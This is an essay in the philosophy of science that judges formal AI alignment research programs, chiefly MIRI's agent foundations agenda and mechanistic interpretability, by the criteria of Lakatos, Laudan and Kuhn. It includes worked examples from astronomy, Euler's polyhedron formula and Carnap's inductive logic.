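# Judging research programs in alignment theory with the criteria of Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn

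## What is being judged, and why a verdict is hard to reach

AI alignment research tries to build systems that do what people intend. Some researchers run experiments in which they train a model, change something in the training and measure how the model behaves. Others work mathematically, and several groups have formally defined a problem, proved results about it and spent years revising the definitions and results. Funders, reviewers and researchers have to decide whether such a line of work is making progress. Philosophers of science argued about the same kind of decision in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly using cases from physics, astronomy and chemistry. Three of them, Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, proposed criteria that we can try applying to alignment theory.

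### Alignment and its formal programs

The word "alignment" covers more than one task. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung separates technical alignment, building a system that robustly pursues the goals its designers intended, from ethical alignment, choosing the right goals. He also distinguishes alignment from capability. A system that loses a video game may lack the skill to win, or it may have the skill but be pursuing a different goal. Researchers worry most about very capable systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

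A formal program states an alignment problem in mathematical definitions and proves a series of results about it. It usually starts with a worry that anyone can follow, for instance that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers then replace the worry with a definition, such as a game with fixed players, moves and payoffs, and prove theorems about it. A typical question, from the research agenda in *Computational Complexity Theory* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is under what conditions a supervision scheme has desirable equilibria, meaning good outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Later, somebody finds a counterexample or notices an assumption that no real system could meet, and the researchers change the definition and start proving again. UK AISI hopes that some intuitive ideas in AI security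 will turn out like entropy in information theory, where a mathematical definition made the subject easier to work on.

Four formal programs differ enough from one another to make good test cases:

- Debate is a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.
- Work on the shutdown problem looks for a design for a capable agent that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it.
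- Logical induction is a formal account of how to hold reasonable probabilities about mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.
- Assistance games are models in which an AI system pursues a person's goals while uncertain what they are.

### Why ordinary tests settle little

Formal programs in alignment are hard to judge because they mostly make no predictions that can be checked on a known date, as an astronomer can check a theory of comets by calculating when one will appear.

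A verdict is hard to reach partly because the systems in question may not exist yet. Much of the theory concerns AI that exceeds people in most or all domains, and researchers can only experiment on substitutes. Dung describes an experiment in which a team trained a stronger language model (GPT-4, for example) on feedback from a much weaker one (GPT-2) and found that the stronger model outperformed its supervisor. The hope is that people could supervise superhuman systems in a similar way. But researchers dispute how far techniques that work on present systems will carry over, so nobody can say with much confidence how strongly such an experiment supports a theory of supervision.

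A correct proof may also concern the wrong definition. Even a rigorous proof establishes only that the theorem holds if the axioms do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) draws this point from Lakatos's early work on mathematics, whose main example was the conjecture that in every polyhedron the number of vertices, minus the edges, plus the faces, equals two. For an ordinary cube that gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, counting both surfaces, it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can rescue the conjecture by deciding that hollow solids are not the polyhedra it was about. If every counterexample is excluded this way, the theorem covers exactly those solids for which the formula holds, which makes it true but uninformative.

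Definitions of "safe" or "honest" carry the same risk. Researchers can prove every theorem correctly, and a computer can check every line, even if the definition leaves out the behavior that originally worried people. Engineers treat defining what a system is for and assessing whether it works as specified as separate jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) calls the first "specification and validation" and the second "verification". A proof helps with verification, but judging whether the specification was right requires other kinds of argument.

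Alignment theory is also hard to judge because it aims for a safe design as well as a true description, whereas astronomers studying comets need only the description. One of the two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that put collective security at risk. A theorem can be true and use the right definition but still be of no use to a designer, because the agent it describes would need unlimited computing time. An impossibility proof, on the other hand, can be very useful if it stops people from building something that could never have worked.

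Whether a design is good also depends partly on values. Dung argues that claims about alignment are "mixed", meaning that they are factual claims in which one of the terms contains a value judgment, such as "harmless" in a study's report that some training made a model more harmless. He is writing about experimental research and sets mathematical research aside, but a mathematical definition of harmlessness would seem to contain the same judgment, made earlier in the process.

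### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

People in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* defines the word as lacking any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is), adds that people roughly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm, and that this is why many of its own projects are searches for definitions. The term comes from Kuhn, and one complaint within the field is that most people who use it have not read him.

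In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. Newton's *Principia* is an example. Researchers who share a paradigm can do what Kuhn called normal science, solving familiar kinds of puzzles by familiar methods. Before a field has a paradigm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, until one of them solves their shared problems so impressively that people leave the other schools to join it. A field therefore needs a result that rival schools admire before it can acquire a paradigm, and it is not enough for its members to explain their assumptions to each other and agree on a vocabulary.

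Kuhn came to think that he had distinguished too sharply between the periods before and after a field acquires a paradigm. He had already called the distinction "much too schematic" in the preface. In a postscript of 1969, after a sympathetic reader had counted at least twenty-two different ways he used the word "paradigm", he separated two main senses: all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares, and the particular solved puzzles that its members copy. He also decided that the early, competing schools have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. The mature kind identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. The communities he had in mind typically had about a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer.

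On this later view, the field of alignment as a whole may well be pre-paradigmatic. But one program within it, with its own model proofs and list of open puzzles, could still be doing well or badly, so the state of the field is a poor reason for declining to judge the program. Dung similarly concludes that some strands of experimental alignment research are unified enough for philosophers of science to study, whatever one says about the whole.

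### Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan

Kuhn spent 1958–59 mainly among social scientists, who disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely did, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers. He asked why the fields differed, and used the idea of paradigms to explain it. He was arguing against the textbook picture in which science grows by adding one fact to another, and against the logical positivists and Karl Popper, who wanted explicit rules for accepting and rejecting theories. Kuhn held that scientists choose between theories by trained judgment and that no rule settles the choice. Many critics took this to mean that science is irrational. Kuhn answered, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, that science as a whole is the best example of rationality we have.

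Lakatos wanted to know what separates science from pseudoscience and, more generally, a better theory from a worse one. Popper had answered that a theory is scientific if its supporters can specify in advance an observation that would refute it. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that scientists "have thick skins" and keep theories that the facts contradict, often rightly. He also thought Kuhn's account left no difference between progress and decay. He proposed judging a long series of connected theories, which he called a research programme, by whether it leads people to new facts.

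Newton's physics was Lakatos's favorite example, and it illustrates most of his terms. The three laws of motion and the law of gravitation form the hard core, the assumptions that members of the program agree not to give up when something goes wrong. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer also needs assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere and so on. These form the protective belt, which members change instead. An anomaly is a problem or counterexample that the program has not dealt with.

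Uranus was an anomaly for a while because it strayed from its computed path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and, as an account on the website Serious Science explains, worked out what an unseen planet would have to be like to cause the deviation. That planet was Neptune. The same approach failed for Mercury, whose orbit shifts in a way that the known bodies do not explain, because no further body was found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers knew of this problem for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein's arrived, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

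A record of successes like Halley's comet could make that reasonable rather than just stubborn. Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of the comet's path and used Newton's theory to calculate when it would return. Lakatos says it came back seventy-two years later, to the minute. Its period is usually given as about seventy-six years, and "to the minute" is probably an exaggeration, but the example doesn't depend on that precision. One rival view at the time held that comets were warnings from an angry God, and another that they moved in straight lines. Neither gave a reason to expect this one to return.

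Laudan began *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by complaining that no existing account of scientific method fitted actual science. Earlier philosophers had mostly explained progress as a succession of rational decisions. Laudan instead explained rationality in terms of progress, and progress as solving problems, with important problems counting for more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Like Kuhn and Lakatos, he judged something long-lived, which he called a research tradition. He gave up on measuring how close a theory is to the truth, since nobody knows what the truth is. He counted conceptual problems, such as contradictions and obscurities, as well as empirical ones, so his account looks well suited to alignment theory, which has many definitions and few experiments. The obvious objection, then and now, is that it is unclear how to count and weigh problems.

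### Informal scores, and what "clearer" would mean

Reviewers and funders mostly use a simpler method, ad hoc scoring, in which they rate programs on criteria chosen for the occasion, with no theory to justify the criteria or their weights. Suppose a funder scores two programs from 1 to 5 on importance, rigor, tractability and the quality of the team. Program A gets 5, 4, 2 and 3, for a total of 14. Program B gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 13, so A wins. If a colleague thinks tractability should count double, the totals become 16 and 17, and B wins. Neither of them has made a mistake, and the method gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

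The philosophers' criteria are worth the extra trouble only if they give clearer verdicts than this, and "clearer" can mean three things. First, two people who read the same papers and work separately reach the same verdict more often. Second, others can check the reasons. If a judge says that a program predicted a result before anyone proved it, a skeptic can check the dates, but a score of 4 for promise can't be checked that way. Third, programs that get good verdicts mostly go on to do better than programs that get bad ones.

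A method of judging research programs might do well by one standard and badly by another. Judges who trained together may agree because they share a prejudice. Two judges may give reasons that anyone can check and still disagree about what to do, since Lakatos, for one, had no rule for when to abandon a declining program. The hardest standard to test is how well verdicts predict a program's later success, because funders act on verdicts. A program that loses its funding after a bad review will probably prove fewer theorems, which will make the review look accurate. A fair test would need programs whose funding did not depend on the judges' verdicts.

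## First step: deciding what counts as one program

Anyone judging whether a research program is making progress first has to decide which papers and assumptions belong to it. Lakatos judged whole series of theories, so a judge who leaves out the failed ones, or adds successes from a neighboring field, can reach a different verdict on the same history. A program's members rarely list the assumptions they refuse to give up, so the judge has to reconstruct them from what the members wrote and did.

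### Writing the program down

A usable reconstruction fits on one page and has six entries. The table lists the best evidence for each entry and a warning sign that someone chose the entry to get the verdict they wanted.

| Entry | Where to look | Sign of a self-serving choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | The earliest dated paper or agenda | It fits what members later solved better than what they first wrote |
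| Hard core | Assumptions that members kept after a counterexample, or repeated years apart | It is so broad that no result could count against it |
| Protective belt | Definitions and models that members changed after a failure | An assumption moves into the belt only once it has failed |
| Rules of thumb for what to try next | Lists of open problems, criteria for choosing topics | Somebody wrote them afterwards, and every result looks planned |
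| Start date | The first agenda, or the first paper that later members build on | It falls just after a failure, or early enough to include other people's successes |
| Rivals | Other groups working on the original problem | The strongest one is missing |

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, called a program's rules of thumb its positive heuristic. Astronomers followed one such rule when they looked for an unseen planet to explain the path of Uranus. The page should also list the program's rivals, because a fact is novel only if no rival predicts it, and leaving out a rival can make the program look better than it is.

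The choice of original problem can change a verdict by itself. Descartes held that a whirling fluid carries the planets around the sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was a fairly rational attempt to explain the planets' motions on the Copernican view. It looks much more rational if Descartes was also trying not to contradict the Church, which taught that the earth does not move. He defined motion relative to the surrounding matter, so by his definition the earth is at rest in the fluid that carries it. A judge should credit him with solving this harder problem only if there is evidence that he was working on it.

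Members of a program know its core best, but they also have the most to gain from describing it generously. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) reconstructed their own field, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain, in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They put the networks into the core as a language for stating theories and left hypotheses about particular networks in the belt. Tiny changes to an image can fool such a network but not a person. Given their core, this failure helps show how to build better models and is not a refutation. They concluded that the field is "highly progressive".

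They may be right, and they acknowledged that their examples lean towards vision, where most of them work. But it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against a language. A program with a language as its core has to be judged entirely by its new predictions, and a skeptic should check which of those predictions neuroscientists could have made without the networks.

### Programs, traditions and paradigms

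Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan would not all draw a program's boundary in the same place. A Lakatosian program has a fixed core, and several programs can compete in one field. Members who give up part of the core have started a new program.

Laudan's research tradition is a family of theories that share assumptions about what the subject consists of and how to study it. Researchers can revise even the central assumptions, as long as they do it gradually, and after a century few of the original ones may be left. Kuhn's paradigm belongs to a community, and a mature field normally has only one at a time. To find it, a judge would first identify the community and then ask whose work its members all copy.

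Suppose a group slowly changes its central assumptions over thirty years. Lakatos would see several programs with short records, while Laudan would see one tradition with a long record, whose old unsolved problems could still count against it. A judge who applies one philosopher's criteria should therefore also use that philosopher's definition of what counts as one program.

### MIRI's agenda as one program

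The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced a research agenda in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The overview paper was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one. Both versions of the paper cover the same six topics, so the new title is not evidence that MIRI had redefined the problem.

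Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, supply most of the entries for a reconstruction:

- **Original problem.** How can people build a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify good goals for it, and make sure that it cooperates when they correct its design?
- **Hard core.** Where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights have to come before the technology.
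- **Rules of thumb.** Choose problems that are tractable, uncrowded, useful for alignment in particular and unsafe to leave to AI systems. Describe an ideal solution first, even if no computer could run it.
- **Protective belt.** The particular formal models. For example, researchers first modeled agents that use formal proof to check whether they can trust a smarter successor. Gödel's theorem got in the way, because such an agent cannot prove that its own kind of reasoning is consistent. Researchers kept the aim and began moving to models that use probabilities.

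The argument for the hard core is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's description makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

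The rivals are researchers who expect to learn about safety mainly by working with real systems. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacked the hard core directly, arguing that safety and capability must develop together.

Four years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) restated the agenda. Standard theories describe an agent as if it were a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. The paper treated most of the old topics as consequences of this one difficulty and grouped them under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Value learning (how a system can learn what people want) and corrigibility (its willingness to accept correction) both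 went under robust delegation. The subsystem alignment heading, which covers parts of an agent that pursue their own goals, was new.

Soares and Fallenstein had justified their topics by their usefulness for alignment. Demski and Garrabrant presented theirs as an intellectual puzzle and mostly declined to connect each problem to a specific way an AI system might fail. This change raises the question of whether it was still the same program, and a critic could call it a degenerating problem-shift.

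But the assumption in the hard core survived. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that the necessary understanding might not develop by default, and Demski and Garrabrant also thought researchers were unlikely to clear up these confusions just by building more capable systems. They wrote that curiosity was not their ultimate reason for the work, and called the result largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 agenda. On this evidence, it is one program with a new presentation. The question is less pressing if the unit is Laudan's research tradition, which can survive a gradual change of purpose.

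### The same work as four programs

A judge could also treat decision theory, logical uncertainty, value learning and corrigibility as four programs, since each had its own supporting paper and open problems. But the topics depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein thought a good account of decisions would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about conclusions an agent has not had time to work out.

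MIRI scored its own progress under both the old topics and the new headings, so we can see how much the grouping matters. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) used a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). The table gives each year's score, with MIRI's predicted score in parentheses.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
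| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification, including value learning | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Robust delegation, which combines most of the last three | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) |

Error tolerance and value specification did badly as separate programs, and neither ever scored above 2. Grouping them with a stronger topic under robust delegation hides their low scores, because the combined score equals the highest of the three every year. MIRI rated each area mainly by its most important results. If we applied the same rule to the whole agenda, it would score 5, 5 and 4, while the averages of the five separate areas are only 2.6, 3.0 and 2.4.

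Grouping also improved MIRI's forecasting record. In 2016 its predictions for the three topics were off by 3, 2 and 1 points, in different directions, while the combined prediction was off by only 1. MIRI itself warned readers that the new categories made its predictions look more accurate than they were.

These are insiders' ratings of importance, and neither Lakatos nor Laudan would accept them as a verdict. But Lakatos's test has a similar weakness. It requires only that some of a program's new predictions prove true, so one successful topic can make a large program progressive. Corrigibility research could then share the credit for logical induction, even though logical induction did not solve corrigibility's problems. This is harder to do under Laudan's measure, because a judge who combines topics must also add up their unsolved problems.

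Drawing the boundary around the institute gives a different result again. In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, about machine learning. Within that agenda, Taylor (2016) took up value specification and error tolerance as problems that already interested mainstream researchers. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the second agenda when two researchers left. A judge has to include that episode if the program is value learning, but can leave it out if the program is only the 2014 agenda. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that more of that year's research had stayed private than its research lead expected, so published work is also an incomplete guide to the institute.

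### The same work as part of academic theory

Soares and Fallenstein traced their questions about decisions back to Pascal, and their questions about assigning probabilities to logical sentences to papers from 1955 and 1964. Their model of learning came from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor for any computable environment, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. If MIRI's work is a late part of academic decision theory and learning theory, the program began at least fifty years earlier. Its hard core is also different, since a decision theorist need not have any view about what should come before superintelligent machines.

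The choice of what counts as one program can reverse a verdict about problem-shifts, as a puzzle in *Embedded Agency* shows. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Surprisingly, the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. If there were a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, the agent would find it and take the $5. "If it takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the agent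 eventually finds it.

Nobody is planning to build a powerful AI system that makes decisions this way. A judge who holds the program to its 2014 problem might say that it has begun to study difficulties it created itself. To a decision theorist, the puzzle is a new case of the old question of how to evaluate an action one will not take. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future systems to be written in formal logic either, but they think such puzzles show that our basic concepts of agency are wrong. One of them avoided the separate question of how much that matters for alignment in the comments on *Embedded Agents*, an online introduction to the same ideas, because they did not want to seem to be justifying their own research.

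The academic boundary suits a historian better than a funder. A grant to MIRI pays only for new work, and Solomonoff's success in 1964 is no reason to expect more from that work. A funder should judge whatever the money would support, whether that is corrigibility research alone or the whole agenda. The funder should write the boundary down before looking at the results and, if another reasonable boundary would change the verdict, report both verdicts.

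### A disagreement about mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. The field is mostly experimental, so it is not a formal program, but its members have argued in public about what belongs in it.

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that it never was, because it inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple units. For example, interpretability researchers look for the images that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. Both fields also count finding a neuron that responds to one celebrity as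 a discovery. Neuroscientists reported one for Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump in 2021.

Within this inherited paradigm Sharkey saw two "waves", or small paradigms. From about 2012 to 2021 researchers looked for meaning in single neurons and found that many respond to several unrelated things. From 2022 they explained this by supposing a network represents more features than it has neurons, and they searched for features in patterns of activity across many neurons. By 2025 Sharkey thought this approach was in crisis too, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of "feature". He suggested that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, a method his team was working on. It divides up the network's weights instead of its activity, and treats mechanisms, rather than features, as the basic units.

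Adam Shai replied by copying Sharkey's paragraphs about the new assumptions and replacing "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition", his name for something close to what researchers were already doing. The paragraphs still made sense. Sharkey answered that he had never called his method a new paradigm or even a new wave. He agreed that it kept most of the earlier ideas but still thought it differed in important ways.

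Any judge can use Shai's rewriting as a check. If an account of a break also fits the old work, it has not identified the break, though there may still be one. Elsewhere in his post, Sharkey gave a more specific difference. The pieces his method finds must add up to the network's original weights, which limits how finely one can divide them. He argued that existing methods tend to split one feature into several because they have no such limit. Researchers can test whether his method avoids this problem. A follower of Lakatos would still have to decide whether "features are the basic units" had been in the hard core or the protective belt.

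Sharkey also conceded that the larger question was partly subjective. He came to the field through neuroscience, and he accepted that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning might reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some people use the field's name for only one research community, while they include earlier and parallel work on language and vision. Sharkey doubted that the answer should much affect what researchers do. It could matter more to a funder, since a grant program for "mechanistic interpretability" would support different people under each definition.

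## Lakatos's test, and what a new prediction means when the results are theorems

Once a judge has written down a program's original problem, core and papers, they can order its successive versions by date and apply Lakatos's test to each change. The test works fairly well for astronomy, but it is less clear how to apply it to a program whose results are theorems. Philosophers and alignment researchers have suggested several ways to do this, and different ways can lead to different verdicts.

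### The test as Lakatos stated it

*The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) starts from a series of theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on. Members of the program make each new theory by adding assumptions to the last one, or by reinterpreting its terms, to deal with some anomaly. Each theory has to keep whatever nobody has refuted in its predecessor. The series is then:

- theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new fact that people did not expect before
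- empirically progressive if some of these predictions also turn out to be true
- progressive if it is both, and degenerating if it is not.

In the case of Uranus, T1 was Newton's laws plus the known planets, and T2 added the unseen planet that turned out to be Neptune. If astronomers had instead exempted Uranus from Newton's laws, they would also have removed the contradiction but predicted nothing new.

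A judge can check for theoretical progress by working out what the new theory implies that the old one did not. Checking for empirical progress requires observations, which may take a very long time to arrive. Finding more instances of what is already known counts as neither kind of progress. Lakatos remarks that "all swans are white" is no advance on "swan A is white", because it only leads people to more white swans.

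A program can make one kind of progress without the other. Lakatos thought that early Marxism made bold predictions, for example that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. These predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program can still be progressive if all its theories have been refuted, as long as each made some new prediction that came true.

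The definition is awkward for untested predictions. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that Venus should show phases like the moon's, which nobody could see without a telescope. Taken literally, the definition makes his program degenerating until somebody looked. Most formal programs in alignment are in this position most of the time, so a judge should also be able to call a program theoretically progressive but untested.

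### When a fact counts as new

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if it contradicted what people expected, and ideally if a rival program ruled it out. Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight is a good example, since nobody had thought of measuring it before. But Mercury's odd orbit was already well known when Einstein explained it in 1915, so by this definition the explanation did not count in his theory's favor, although most physicists thought it was one of the theory's greatest strengths.

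In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed an amendment under which a fact is new with respect to a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that guided the hypothesis's construction. Zahar argued that Mercury's orbit then counts as new for Einstein's theory, because Einstein was not trying to explain it. Lakatos accepted the amendment and called the result "an unexpected present". John Worrall later restated the idea as a rule against using a fact twice, once to build a theory and again to support it.

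The amendment changes the verdict on Copernicus. If the planets circle the sun, then each planet must sometimes appear to move backwards, as the earth overtakes it or it overtakes the earth. For a planet outside the earth's orbit, the time *t* between one such episode and the next is given by

1/*t* = 1/*E* − 1/*P*,

where *E* is the earth's period (one year) and *P* is the planet's. Mars takes about 1.88 years to go round the sun, so *t* is about 2.1 years. For any outer planet *t* must be more than a year. Astronomers had known this since antiquity, but Ptolemy had to adjust his model to fit it, whereas it follows from Copernicus's basic picture. So on Zahar's definition Copernicus had support immediately. On the original one he had none until Galileo saw the phases of Venus, which Lakatos dates to 1616, though Galileo actually saw them in 1610. Carrier (1988), in *On Novel Facts*, doubts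 that Zahar's version fits the history better, because few astronomers went over to Copernicus before that observation.

Alan Musgrave raised a more serious objection in 1974. If two scientists arrive at the same theory by different routes, the theory can score differently under Zahar's definition for each of them, and the judge has to study their biographies. Carrier shows how hard this can be with Antoine Lavoisier's theory of combustion. Historians have traced it to the fizzing of gases out of solids, the weight that metals gain when heated, the composition of acids, the burning of diamonds, and a theory of what gases are. The weight gain can support Lavoisier's theory if he started from the fizzing, but not if he started from the weight gain itself.

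Even Zahar's main example is doubtful. Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the effect from an earlier version of the theory and got less than half the observed value.

Several philosophers tried to repair the definition. The table applies each version to Mercury.

| A fact counts as new if | Proposed by | Does Mercury's orbit support Einstein? | Main difficulty |
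|---|---|---|---|
| People did not expect it, and ideally a rival ruled it out | Lakatos | No | It gives no credit for explaining known facts |
| It was not part of the problem the scientist set out to solve | Zahar | Only if Einstein was not aiming at it | The judge needs a biography |
| The scientist did not know it | Michael Gardner | No | It rewards ignorance |
| Nobody would need it to construct the theory | Gerard Radnitzky | Probably | It is clear only in simple cases, such as a number fitted to data |
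| The theory also explains a second, independent fact that the rival cannot | Carrier | Yes, because the theory also explains the bending of starlight | The judge has to decide what counts as one fact |

Carrier's version seems the most practical for judging formal programs, since it depends on what a theory explains and not on what its inventor was thinking. When a judge does need to know what the inventor was thinking, it is easier to find out in alignment than in eighteenth-century chemistry, because researchers usually introduce a definition with motivating examples in a dated paper or forum post. A judge can then not count those examples as support for the definition and look for support elsewhere.

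### What a theorem predicts

A theorem by itself predicts nothing about the world, and no experiment can refute it. If we apply Lakatos's test literally, it therefore classes all of pure mathematics as degenerating, which is clearly wrong.

String theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, has a milder form of the problem. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, report that physicists had worked on it for decades without deriving a new testable prediction. But string theorists make claims about the physical world and still hope to test them, whereas a theorem about an idealized agent is not yet a claim about any real agent.

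Mathematics does have something like theoretical progress, though. Euler's formula for polyhedra (vertices − edges + faces = 2) fails for the hollow cube and also for a square picture frame, where 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A mathematician can respond by restricting the formula to solids without tunnels, but this excludes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, for which the formula does hold, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

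A better response is to find out what the number depends on. If no face has a hole in it, the answer is two minus twice the number of tunnels. That covers the old cases, explains the picture frame and gives −2 for a frame with two openings, which nobody had to look at first. (The drilled cube has two ring-shaped faces, and they make up for its tunnel.)

The same comparison applies to definitions in alignment. Suppose someone finds an agent that meets a program's definition of "safe" but is obviously dangerous. Researchers can add a clause that excludes this agent, or they can find a definition that gives a reason to exclude it and also settles other cases. Only the second response is theoretically progressive. Extending a theorem from two agents to three often just adds another expected case rather than a new prediction.

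This helps a judge compare two repairs, but it is of little help in judging a whole program, because researchers could repair every definition in the best possible way and still be working on the wrong thing. Corfield makes a related complaint in *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process*. He thinks Lakatos's early work on mathematics accounts only for changes to a concept's definition and leaves out more fundamental kinds of development.

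### Drift from the original problem

Lakatos himself judged a mathematical program, the inductive logic that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on from the 1940s until his death in 1970. Inductive logic uses exact rules to express how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Popper's supposed refutations of this work all failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a commentator who said that Carnap got an A+ by the standards for marking student essays. Lakatos accepted this and still thought that the program had gone badly wrong.

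Carnap was not making predictions that Lakatos could check. In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978, first published in 1968), Lakatos therefore compared the problems that people were now solving with the one they had started from. He called the change a progressive problem-shift if the new problems were more interesting, and a degenerating one if they were less interesting. Members of a program may not notice the shift, because a busy program always has dozens of puzzles to solve.

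Carnap's steps are easiest to follow with an urn of black and white balls.

1. In 1950 Carnap put forward a single rule. If *b* of the *n* balls drawn so far are black, the probability that the next one is black is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 99 black balls in a row, this is 100/101.
2. A scientific law is about all cases and not just the next one. By the same rule, after 99 black balls the probability that the next *m* are all black is 100/(100 + *m*). That is a half for the next 100 balls and 1% for the next 9,900, and it keeps falling towards zero. So if there are infinitely many balls, "all the balls are black" has probability zero however many black ones we have seen. Carnap turned to measuring support for a law's next instance instead.
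3. In 1952 he replaced the single rule with a family of rules, (*b* + *λ*/2)/(*n* + *λ*), where *λ* is any positive number. Someone who chooses a small *λ* learns quickly from the draws, and someone who chooses a large one stays close to a half. After one black ball, *λ* = 2 gives 67% and *λ* = 10 gives 55%. Logic alone does not determine which to use.
4. In later work he allowed a still larger family and let researchers choose their assumptions to suit each investigation.

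Lakatos thought that Carnap set out to show which scientific theories the evidence supports, but ended up with a method for keeping a person's beliefs consistent with one another and could not tell whether those beliefs were reasonable. Lakatos considered this much less interesting than the original problem, so he called the change a degenerating problem-shift.

Groves (2016), in *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*, defends Carnap by disputing what the original problem was. In 1950 Carnap described his system as a corrected reconstruction of how people already reason from evidence. Three years later he compared it to Aristotle's logic, which states the rules of something people already did. If this was the aim all along, Carnap never promised to find the one true rule, so he did not retreat from that goal. Over time, he and his colleagues also described more kinds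 of reasoning, such as reasoning from similar cases.

I think a judge should accept much of this defense. Carnap did narrow his aims somewhat, since in 1952 he still expected a person to use one rule for every problem, and later he did not. But this change is smaller than the one Lakatos described. Carnap's defenders can also point out that in 1966 Jaakko Hintikka published a system in which laws can have a probability above zero, so other people were solving the problem in step 2.

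It is harder for a defender to show that anybody used the results. If the aim was to produce useful rules, then their use in science is the natural equivalent of a confirmed prediction, and scientists didn't use them much. Carnap himself complained that statisticians paid him little attention. "Theoretically progressive but untested" is therefore a fairer verdict than "degenerating", though a program can't claim it forever.

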